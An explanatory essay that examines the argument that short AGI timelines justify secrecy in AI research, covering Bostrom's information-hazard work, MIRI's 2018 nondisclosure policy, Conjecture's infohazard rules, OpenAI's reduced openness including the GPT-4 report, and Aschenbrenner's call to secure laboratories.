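# Short AGI timelines as a justification for secrecy: the argument, its critics and the evidence

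## The argument and the kinds of secrecy it defends

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some AI researchers, companies and writers on security believe AGI is close and therefore call for secrecy about research results, the inner workings of the leading models and sometimes even the reasons for believing it is close. Critics answer that such claims serve the people who make them and that outsiders cannot check them. Others agree that AGI is close but conclude that developers should disclose more.

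A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives, though people often quote a single year from it. "Short" has no fixed meaning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that, within fifty years, machines would outperform humans at every task surveyed. A forecast of twenty years was short by that standard, but it is long to someone who expects AGI in three. Definitions of AGI also differ, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Some forecasters prefer to forecast *transformative AI*, AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI.

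*Capabilities research* makes AI systems more able, and *alignment research* makes them pursue what their developers intend. The same result can contribute to both, so a person who works only on alignment may still hesitate to publish. *Model weights* are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without repeating the training. An *information hazard* is a risk from spreading true information.

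### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the case for secrecy runs like this:

1. AGI is likely to arrive soon.
2. Certain information, if it spread, would bring AGI sooner or put it into worse hands.
3. Withholding that information would prevent this, or at least delay it.
4. The good that withholding does exceeds what it costs.

Conclusion: those who have the information should withhold it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone can believe that AGI is two years away and still see no point in secrecy, because they expect rivals to find the same method within a month (which contradicts premise 3) or because they think outsiders would have caught a dangerous mistake that the secrecy hid (which counts against premise 4). A researcher who rejects premise 1 and thinks AGI is a century away may still favour secrecy in some cases, such as declining to publish a tool for automated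 fraud, but for reasons unrelated to the timeline.

Disputes about short timelines and secrecy concern different premises of the argument. Two concern premise 1. One is about how near AGI is, and the other is about whether people inside AI companies know more than people outside, which affects who is in a position to assert the premise and how anyone else could check it. Researchers who withhold results for fear of hastening AGI rely most on premise 2. Whether secrecy slows rivals is a question about premise 3, and whether a shorter timeline favours secrecy or scrutiny is a question about premise 4. Critics who call the claims self-serving argue that the people asserting premises 1 and 4 are poor judges of them because they gain if others believe them.

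Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, made a similar division when explaining why AI researchers disagree about publishing. They pointed to beliefs about risks (misuse on one side, power concentrated in a few rich laboratories and nations on the other), efficacy (whether another group would release the same thing anyway, or whether a delay would allow time to build defences) and future needs (how soon much more dangerous systems will exist). They drew a milder conclusion from the last of these than the argument above does. If dangerous systems are coming soon, they wrote, it may be worth working out publication norms early, even if present systems do not need them. That is a reason to have a procedure for deciding what to publish, which could well lead to publication.

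### Where the reasoning comes from

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm. Several of his categories fit AI well. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a capable developer who has the general idea can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps others build it, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one item among many that are already public, which spares an adversary the search. An AI laboratory might therefore reveal a good deal by releasing its training code, by remarking that an approach works, or just by visibly committing resources to it.

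This is the basis for premise 2 but not for the other premises, and Bostrom did not present it as support for them. He listed the harms and left open how they weigh against the benefits of information. He also gave reasons to doubt premise 3. Clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. He also suggested that the leading side in weapons research may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of technology beyond the enemy's level. If so, racing ahead only makes both sides advance faster.

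He also offered little support for premise 4. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing about it, because ignorance is often more dangerous. When partial information causes the harm, the remedy may be to release more. He added that policies of restriction have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose access to secrets is the chief source of their power. So the critics' main complaint already appears in the paper from which defenders of secrecy take their terms.

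Six years later, Bostrom (2017) turned to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. He thought nearly any increase in openness would be desirable in the short run. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so sharing spreads existing techniques at little cost, though the gain is small because so much is already public. The effect is less clear over a somewhat longer period, because companies that cannot profit from their discoveries may invest less in making them. His best guess was still that a laboratory that chose on its own to be more open about basic research would speed progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm in the near and medium term.

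He saw the long run differently. His concerns there were how to make extremely advanced AI do what its designers intend and how to ensure that whoever controls it serves the common good. He thought that bringing such AI sooner was a drawback of openness, because it would leave less time for safety work. But this was not his main worry, since he expected extra openness to have only a modest effect on speed.

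He was far more concerned about how close the race would be. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front. In his example, making an AI controllable takes six months of further work after the rest of the system is fully functional. A developer with a year's lead has time to do that work, but one with a month's lead who stops to do it may lose first place to a less careful competitor. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

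At least on Bostrom's analysis, the "worse hands" half of premise 2 is stronger than the "sooner" half. But the "worse hands" half holds only if the leader would use its lead to improve safety, since secrecy may give a developer room to pause without ensuring that it does.

Bostrom also saw long-run drawbacks to secrecy. Openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI, and it lets outside experts work on safety. He suspected that outsiders help safety work more than capabilities work, because developers get constant feedback on whether a system performs but much less on whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about safety. He allowed one exception, that an unusually altruistic and careful group might do worse by letting in less conscientious people. But he added in a footnote that most groups will think they fit that description whether or not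 they do, and that the point "could therefore easily support rationalizations".

The same paper links timelines to secrecy near its end. Bostrom reasoned that if the dangerous sort of AI is reasonably far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it now does little to make the race closer. Premise 1 matters because, when the final stage is near, a method published today has had little time to spread before the race is decided. A developer might then plan to start open and close at the right moment. Bostrom objected that openness a developer can revoke is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, and such a promise was among the main reasons for wanting openness. He also noted that opening up later may be easier than closing down later, which would favour starting closed.

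Between 2018 and 2020, machine-learning researchers argued over similar questions, mostly with present-day misuse in mind. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, as computer-security researchers do with unfixed flaws, and warned against citing misuse when the real motive is corporate competitiveness. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, some researchers supported the decision, while others, as Whittlestone and Ovadya recount, called it futile or a bid for publicity. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that by 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to submit impact statements and had rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

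### What there is to keep secret

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. That is a better question than whether AI should be open. Bostrom similarly wrote that openness has many dimensions, and that a developer can be open in one and closed in another. The argument from short timelines needs to be judged separately for research results, weights and training methods, the existence and abilities of internal models, and the reasons for the forecast, because a sound reason for hiding one may not be a reason for hiding another.

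The first kind of secrecy covers research results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would share less of its work by default. If a team discovered a way to train a given model with half the computing power, every rival who read the paper could train a stronger model the next month. A discovery like this is the strongest case for premise 2. But the team could keep the method secret and still tell the public what its own models can do, because a list of abilities doesn't reveal the method.

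Keeping a model's weights secret is different from keeping its training methods secret. For GPT-2, OpenAI first published a paper and a smaller version of the model, then released the full model eight months later. It said it feared that people would use the full model maliciously, which was a reason to withhold the weights, but it saw no need to hide the research or the larger model's existence. Writers on security use the term *algorithmic secrets* for unpublished methods and insights that would let others build a comparable model faster or more cheaply. Unlike a thief who copies one model's weights, a rival who learns the methods can also build the next model.

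Researchers themselves make such distinctions. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those asked about each item, 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought that they must always share the trained model. The survey also found that 59% supported some review before publication of work that might do harm. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the low response rate cannot easily explain the gap between 84% and 22%.

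An AI company may also conceal that a model exists, or what it can do. Suppose a company has an internal model that finds flaws in widely used software faster than anyone can repair them. The danger of theft is an excellent reason to lock up the weights, but not to hide the model's abilities from the government or the people who maintain the software, who could use the warning and could not build the model from it. Bostrom argued more generally that openness about capabilities and plans helps societies prepare and does not require technical detail. A separate argument for secrecy is that news of a success may spur competitors. Bostrom cited a simple model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which knowing more about one another's capabilities makes developers race harder even if they learn nothing about design. A company that relies on this argument has to defend it separately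 from the argument about stolen weights.

The last kind of secrecy concerns the reasons for the forecast. A researcher who says "AGI is five years away, and I cannot tell you why" may be relying on an unpublished experiment, in which case whatever justifies hiding the experiment also justifies withholding the reasons. That justification doesn't apply if the forecast rests on a trend in public test scores, because rivals can already see the trend. Someone might still claim an attention hazard, but would have to explain what harm comes from drawing attention to a trend that everybody in the field has seen. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, objected to secrecy about forecasts in a 2019 essay. Because the hidden reasons are the evidence for premise 1, outsiders have to take on trust the claim that was meant to justify hiding them.

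## Researchers who withhold results so as not to hasten AGI

A company usually benefits from keeping a training method secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is acting out of caution or self-interest. MIRI, a research nonprofit, had no product to protect, and when it stopped publishing most of its work in 2018, it gave up the usual way such organizations attract donors and recruits and build a reputation. Its reasons are therefore a good test of whether a sincere fear of hastening AGI can justify keeping research secret.

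Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the policy that November in a post written with help from several colleagues. MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

### MIRI's reasons

Soares described MIRI's aim as *deconfusion*, meaning getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but their successors worked out concepts that a student can now learn. Soares believed that people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization", or "aiming" a powerful AI at a chosen task. MIRI's newest projects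 also looked for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, in the hope of building AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares gave no technical details.

He gave five reasons for the policy. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. Half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders, much as Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks were less useful to physicists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell drew from them. Researchers would find the important insights sooner if they didn't have to stop and justify their intuitions to a wide audience. They had some grounds to fear that an insight into alignment would also make AI more capable, and they thought more freely when they could set that fear aside. Even if the fear turned out to be silly, the policy let them share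 an idea with colleagues right away and assess its dangers before releasing it more widely.

Only the last two reasons concern the danger of hastening AGI. The others would support working privately for a time on any urgent and difficult problem. Soares defended the fear of hastening AGI with two comparisons.

Soares first compared MIRI's possible insights to interval arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, and the errors can build up. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so if a quantity lies between 4 and 9, the program calculates that its square root lies between 2 and 3. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumes, but it doesn't make calculations any faster. Someone who discovers such a method can publish it without helping anyone train a stronger neural network. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this,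 it should spread them as widely as possible.

Soares's second comparison was with probability theory. Knowing probability theory is not enough to write a program that recognises cats in photographs, and an engineer can write one while hardly thinking about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. No eighteenth-century mathematician could have foreseen this use in machine learning. A theory of how to align AI might likewise lead to new ways of making AI more capable, and Soares saw no reliable way to predict which kind of insight MIRI would find. He concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its results, and that the delays might be very long.

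The comparison with probability theory shows that an apparently harmless idea can eventually feed capabilities, but not how often this happens. It is also in some tension with Soares's second reason, because he conceded that machine-learning researchers had found no practical use for MIRI's earlier theories, such as logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. If outsiders had no use for the work, one might expect it to be harmless. Soares could answer that he was worried about what others might build on the ideas five or ten years later. That answer is coherent, but a researcher could say the same of almost any theoretical result, so it gives little help in deciding which ones to withhold.

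His claim about freer thinking is easier to assess. He and other researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose implications they had not yet examined. He thought these ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. When MIRI held "closed" retreats, where everybody understood that the ideas would stay in the room, participants reported that their brainstorming went further. This is some evidence, but it is self-reported, and retreats may help for other reasons. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, observed that small research retreats tend to produce unusually good conversations, which he attributed largely to their novelty and fixed length.

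Soares acknowledged that secrecy would have drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and to raise money from donors who could not see what they were paying for. It would get less criticism from visitors and outside researchers, and would do less to speed up the work of others who cared about the same problems. Keeping secrets would also take time and strain relationships. He expected MIRI to experience most of these drawbacks in full. He also said that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

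### What timelines had to do with it

People in this debate use "timelines" in two ways. Having short timelines means believing that AGI is near, while "advancing" or "accelerating" timelines means bringing AGI nearer. Someone can fear advancing timelines without having short ones, and MIRI's case for secrecy only makes sense if readers distinguish the two.

MIRI felt a sense of urgency because it believed AGI might be near. Soares wrote that its staff were quite uncertain how long humanity had, but that many of them were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. This urgency supported secrecy only indirectly, through the claim that researchers make faster progress when they don't have to explain themselves.

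Soares thought that one argument for secrecy, the danger of feeding capabilities research, was stronger if timelines were long. If existing deep-learning methods are already on the brink of AGI, a new theoretical insight has little time to influence how anyone builds it, so publishing does little harm. If AGI is further away, other people have time to develop the insight first. Many at MIRI thought short timelines at least plausible, but they disagreed among themselves, and Soares did not want to adopt a publication policy that would be safe only if timelines were short.

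In 2017 Bostrom argued nearly the opposite, that publishing matters more when the final stage is near. He was thinking of methods that a competitor can use as soon as it learns of them, whereas Soares was thinking of ideas that take years to produce results. MIRI is therefore a poor example of reasoning directly from "AGI is near" to "we should keep our research secret", though critics have often cited it as one. The policy Soares announced did not cover forecasts, and he told readers that his colleagues disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

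### How the undisclosed research turned out

A year after announcing the policy, MIRI reported steady progress on the new projects but disappointment with the concrete results. In December 2020 it gave up the projects as its main line of work. Soares wrote in MIRI's update that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than the institute had expected. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the projects, and the rest moved on to different experiments.

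The failure of MIRI's secret research does not prove that secrecy was a mistake, since plenty of open research also fails. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. But the significant speed-up he had predicted in 2018 was not enough to save the project, which by his account was moving too slowly. Because MIRI had not published the ideas, few outsiders could help him decide among the three explanations. Others who have the same ideas may also spend years repeating MIRI's attempt.

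The benefits are just as hard to establish. If the theory was wrong, it may have contained nothing that capabilities researchers could use, in which case secrecy prevented no harm. But a failed approach to alignment may also have contained a good idea for making AI more powerful, in which case MIRI was right to keep quiet. Outsiders cannot tell which is true. By contrast, MIRI published much of its older Agent Foundations programme, which includes logical induction. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was giving only his own opinion, later called that team's work "a slam dunk at the time", and readers can check that claim against the published papers.

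Two of the difficulties Soares had feared, in hiring and fundraising, proved manageable. At the end of 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten researchers in two years. According to MIRI (2019), it had added eight by December 2019, and a ninth was due to start two months later. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, and because it had other large gifts as well, MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser. It might have hired more people and raised more money if it had shown its results, but donors and applicants were evidently willing to support or join it without seeing them.

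By 2020 Soares was citing the nearness of AGI as a reason to drop a slow project. He argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline and that a group moving too slowly to meet it should try something else. Most of MIRI's remaining research stayed undisclosed by default.

The larger change came a few years later, when MIRI turned towards policy and public communication. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was simply doing research and was not trying to persuade anyone of anything. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. One reader welcomed the change in a comment on the update but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could make the switch. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the institute cited a book and the publicity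 around it as evidence that it could succeed at something it had never tried before.

MIRI's leaders spoke more in public as they lost hope that research would be ready in time. This did not retract the 2018 policy, because one can warn people about AGI without publishing alignment theory. But under that policy MIRI had asked outsiders to accept the drawbacks of secrecy for the sake of research that might be finished before AGI arrived, and it no longer expected anyone to finish such research in time.

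### Secrecy among colleagues

The 2018 post gave the MIRI leadership's view of secrecy, while Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) gave a former researcher's. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so most of what she recalls happened before MIRI announced its policy.

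In Taylor's account, secrecy grew as timelines shortened. Early in 2017, the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player, a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. The institute then became very secretive, and many of Taylor's colleagues worked on projects she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar ones in touch.

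If Taylor remembers this correctly, it weakens Soares's later argument that researchers benefit from sharing ideas internally before anyone worries about the consequences. They can't do much of that if they aren't allowed to ask what a colleague is doing. The rule also protected very little, since nobody could work out a new training method just from knowing that a colleague had a secret project.

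Taylor also recalls being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would come, on the grounds that a real conversation about the subject would make AI arrive sooner. She does not name the person who told her this, and it was not part of the policy that Soares published, so it does not show that MIRI as an institution hid its reasons for expecting AGI. But it is an example of the fear of hastening AGI spreading from technical results to forecasts, which was the subject of her earlier 2019 essay. Someone else in the community told her that to doubt AGI was coming soon, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. (She added later that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject that way of arguing.) Such pressure makes it hard for a researcher to test the belief that supposedly justifies it.

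Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations. He gave two examples, her reading of some of Yudkowsky's tweets and her summary of his own views on how humanity might use advanced AI safely. Neither concerned the secrecy rules. Taylor had also connected the atmosphere at MIRI with a mental-health crisis she had in 2017, while a psychiatrist who commented on her post blamed the influence of a different social circle. That disagreement does not affect her account of the rules.

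Her explanation of why the rules appeared is less reliable than her description of them. She saw timelines shorten and secrecy increase in the same year and inferred that one had caused the other. Soares said MIRI had not adopted the formal policy years earlier because of its drawbacks, which became easier to accept once money was less scarce and other groups had taken up the work of persuading people. Both may be partly right, since a group that feels more hurried will also put up with more inconvenience.

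### Conjecture's rules

MIRI published its reasons for secrecy but few details of how the secrecy worked from day to day. The alignment start-up Conjecture gave few reasons but published its written rules, the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), so that others could hold it to them and perhaps adopt something similar. The rules cover anything that might speed up the development of AGI, and explicitly exclude information that would merely embarrass the company.

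Conjecture's rules are based on a probability calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 0.99^30, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. Conjecture concluded that it could not share secrets with the whole company and expect them to stay secret. By the same calculation, a secret known to only five people, each with a 95% chance of keeping it, survives 77% of the time. The calculation assumes that one person's lapse doesn't affect the chance of another's, which is doubtful in a small office where people talk to each other, but the case for telling fewer people doesn't depend on the exact figures.

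Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it, and a private one has a list of groups. Only the chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. But a secret project can become private only if Leahy and everyone working on it agree, and making it public requires another unanimous vote and the support of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who deliberately leaks information is fired, including senior managers.

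Conjecture's list of presumed hazards includes code, techniques and theories that train neural networks faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a speed-up that somebody else has already published. Revealing that interest is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Conjecture was assuming that competitors would watch it to see which methods it thought worth trying, which is a strong assumption for a small start-up to make.

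The company believed that AGI was not many years off and that other developers were racing towards it, which made leaks seem more dangerous. It also pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years, so secrecy should be less of a problem for people with short timelines. This second point, which Soares had not made, is a good one. It supports premise 3 of the argument for secrecy, that withholding works, in exactly the cases where premise 1 is true. But it only covers leaks, and a rival may still discover the method independently.

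Conjecture acknowledged that its secrecy rules had drawbacks. It thought that 99% of ideas are useful only for prompting other people's thinking, and so have no value unless they are shared. It expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on employees whose friends were mostly their colleagues, and worried that lonely or stressed employees would be more likely to reveal secrets. Readers raised further problems. One, from the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, predicted that waiting for permission to bring in a collaborator would delay projects by months, and that a chief executive who alone knew all the secrets would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because every member of a secret project has a veto.

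The rules also cover who decides in much more detail than how to decide. Conjecture promised better guidelines on what should count as secret once it had some months of experience. One reader asked what to do if he needed to discuss capabilities to convince a friend that timelines were short. The written policy does not settle that case, although the case is one of the most important for anyone who wants others to believe premise 1.

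### The complaint that caution stops useful work

By 2023 some people in the alignment field thought that withholding research had gone too far. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, makes this complaint most fully. It distinguishes ways of slowing AI by whom they affect. A law binds everyone, and an agreement among the leading companies binds those that sign it. When individuals refuse to work on AI or don't publish their alignment research, they slow down only the people who already worry about the risks. Everyone else carries on, so AGI arrives a little later at best.

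The author weighed this small benefit against several drawbacks. The people who build the most advanced systems never see the withheld research. Researchers who cannot talk freely to one another do worse work. Building an aligned general intelligence also requires knowing something about how to build a general intelligence at all, so a researcher who avoids every topic with implications for capabilities will avoid the most promising ones.

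Soares had made almost the same observation in 2018, that the deepest insights might lie among ideas that were only probably safe, and that researchers who censored themselves would miss them. He proposed letting researchers think in private, whereas the essay's author would have them think and publish openly. They disagree about how much harm publication does and how much researchers need outsiders.

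On the second point, the essay quotes a MIRI researcher who had come to think that the institute was "overly cautious with infosec". By this account, MIRI's leaders feared that their way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. The researcher thought they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. An insider's judgment on such an uncertain chain of events counts for more than an outsider's suspicion, though other insiders may well disagree. Soares, for one, had not changed his mind in general, and the essay quotes him encouraging researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities.

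The essay's author never estimates how much withholding results would delay AGI, and leaves readers to judge for themselves. Without an estimate, it is hard to accept the author's claim that the harms of withholding outweigh the benefits on nearly any view. One commenter judged that safety researchers' net contribution to capabilities so far "effectively rounds to zero", with some interpretability work as a possible exception. If that is right, there was little to gain by withholding their work. Another commenter argued that mistaken caution is the less harmful error, because it slows capabilities research even more than it slows alignment. That seems implausible here, since a handful of alignment researchers who stop publishing slow their own field a great deal and the much larger field of AI hardly at all.

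The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who had also commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy, wrote the most useful reply. He agreed that most of the drawbacks were real but objected to any blanket rule, whether to keep research secret or to ignore its effect on timelines. He could not say who was right about MIRI because he did not know its secrets. He publishes some of his own ideas and withholds others, and said he never knows whether he has chosen correctly.

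Byrnes also described a case in which he thought withholding was clearly right. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would matter a great deal if true, and that anyone building AGI will have to discover. The researcher can keep it private, perhaps go on thinking about it, and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. This gives capabilities researchers no help and only postpones the safety work that depends on the idea. The argument is better than MIRI's case for secrecy because it applies to particular ideas and gives a reason to expect the secrecy to end. But it requires enough time to do the postponed safety work after someone else publishes the idea and before AGI arrives.

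## Laboratories that disclose less as AGI approaches

MIRI and Conjecture feared that their ideas would help other people build AGI too soon. The leading AI companies are trying to build it themselves, so they need other reasons for disclosing less. They and their supporters have argued that rival companies or foreign governments could use published methods or stolen weights to catch up. They have also argued that the strongest models may be too dangerous to release, because people would misuse them or because nobody can reliably control them.

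Fear of rivals is a reason to hide training methods and guard weights, while the danger of a model is a reason only to limit who can run it. Neither reason requires AGI to be near, and companies often give several reasons at once without saying how much each matters.

### OpenAI's plan to become less open

When OpenAI started in late 2015, its leaders gave interviews praising open-source AI. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, to object that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the risk to the world. He referred Musk to a blog post that made the case at length. The exchange later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

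Ilya Sutskever, another founder, summarised the blog post for Musk. It concerned a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI's abilities grow so fast that nobody has time to react. According to his summary, if a hard takeoff is possible and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". In his view, the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

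Sutskever wanted OpenAI to close as AGI came nearer because he feared a reckless developer, and to stay open until then because openness helped it compete for staff. Few documents state so plainly a policy under which a laboratory would publish a result one year and withhold a similar one later because AGI had come closer. Bostrom criticised such a plan a year later, pointing out that a promise of openness is not credible if the developer can revoke it. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it published its work had no way of knowing about the email.

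OpenAI (2024) published the email in March 2024, in a reply to Musk's lawsuit, to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. His "Yup" is good evidence that he had. But OpenAI quoted only the sentences about becoming less open in the main text of its reply. It cut the passage about a hard takeoff, which gave the safety reason for closing, and the parenthesis about recruitment, which gave the self-interested reason for staying open.

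OpenAI announced a milder version of the plan in its 2018 Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and called the timeline uncertain. OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It did not give competition as a reason for publishing less. It also did not say how near AGI would have to be, or what sort of concern would be serious enough, so nobody could later check whether the conditions for publishing less had been met.

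Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter suggested that the trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would need to know how far the other project had got and how careful it was, which is hard if every laboratory hides its progress as it nears AGI. The two parts of the Charter are compatible only if laboratories that stop publishing their methods still disclose how close they are to AGI.

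### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

Five years later OpenAI stopped describing how it had built its best model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many test results, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers, and a long discussion of the model's risks. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing used, how it assembled the data and how it carried out the training.

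OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not cite the nearness of AGI. Because it gave competition and safety together, readers cannot tell which reason applied to which omission. For example, a competitor could use the amount of computing to plan its own spending, but a criminal who cannot afford a training run could do nothing with the figure. OpenAI could still argue that publishing it would make other laboratories race harder, but that safety reason would itself depend on competition.

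OpenAI used one part of the report to show that it could predict a large model's performance in advance. It trained smaller models by the same method, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their results. Here L is the model's final error in predicting text, C is the computing used, and a, b and c are constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's error with high accuracy. The graph sets GPT-4's computing power to 1 and gives the smaller models' as fractions of that, so readers can see how well the prediction worked without learning how much computing GPT-4 needed. A laboratory could publish evidence about the pace of progress, and so about timelines, in the same way without giving away its methods.

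OpenAI also promised to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. OpenAI would choose these advisers. Premise 4 of the argument for secrecy, that withholding does more good than harm, requires a judgment about this trade-off.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

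Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, gives the most detailed argument that short AGI timelines justify secrecy. OpenAI had recently fired him from its Superalignment team, according to Every's *The AGI in 2027 Thesis*. He believed that American laboratories were about to lose the world's most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party.

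In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that by then models might do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This is narrower than doing nearly all cognitive work, but he cared about it most because such models could speed up AI research itself. He reached the date by extending three trends: companies were using more computing power for training, algorithms were becoming more efficient, and developers were removing obstacles that kept models from using abilities they already had, for instance by giving them tools. In four years these trends had produced the improvement from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected another improvement of that size by the end of 2027.

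He recognised one serious obstacle, which he called the data wall. Companies had already trained their models on much of the internet, so training larger ones would soon stop working unless somebody found a new approach. He thought they would find one, partly because people in the industry seemed confident, but he acknowledged that any results were proprietary. He also complained that laboratories' silence made it harder to measure how fast algorithms were improving, one of his three trends. The timeline he used to argue that laboratories should guard their secrets better was therefore already harder to check because of what they withheld.

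The data wall also explains why Aschenbrenner thought researchers were discovering the key methods at that time. If larger models are not enough, AGI depends on finding a way past the wall. The candidates included *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and training on data that models generate themselves. For AGI to arrive in 2027, researchers had to be working out these methods in 2024 or soon after, and they could then use them in every later training run. A thief would gain far more from these methods than from GPT-4's weights. In his security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner concluded that algorithmic secrets needed AGI-level protection years before weights did.

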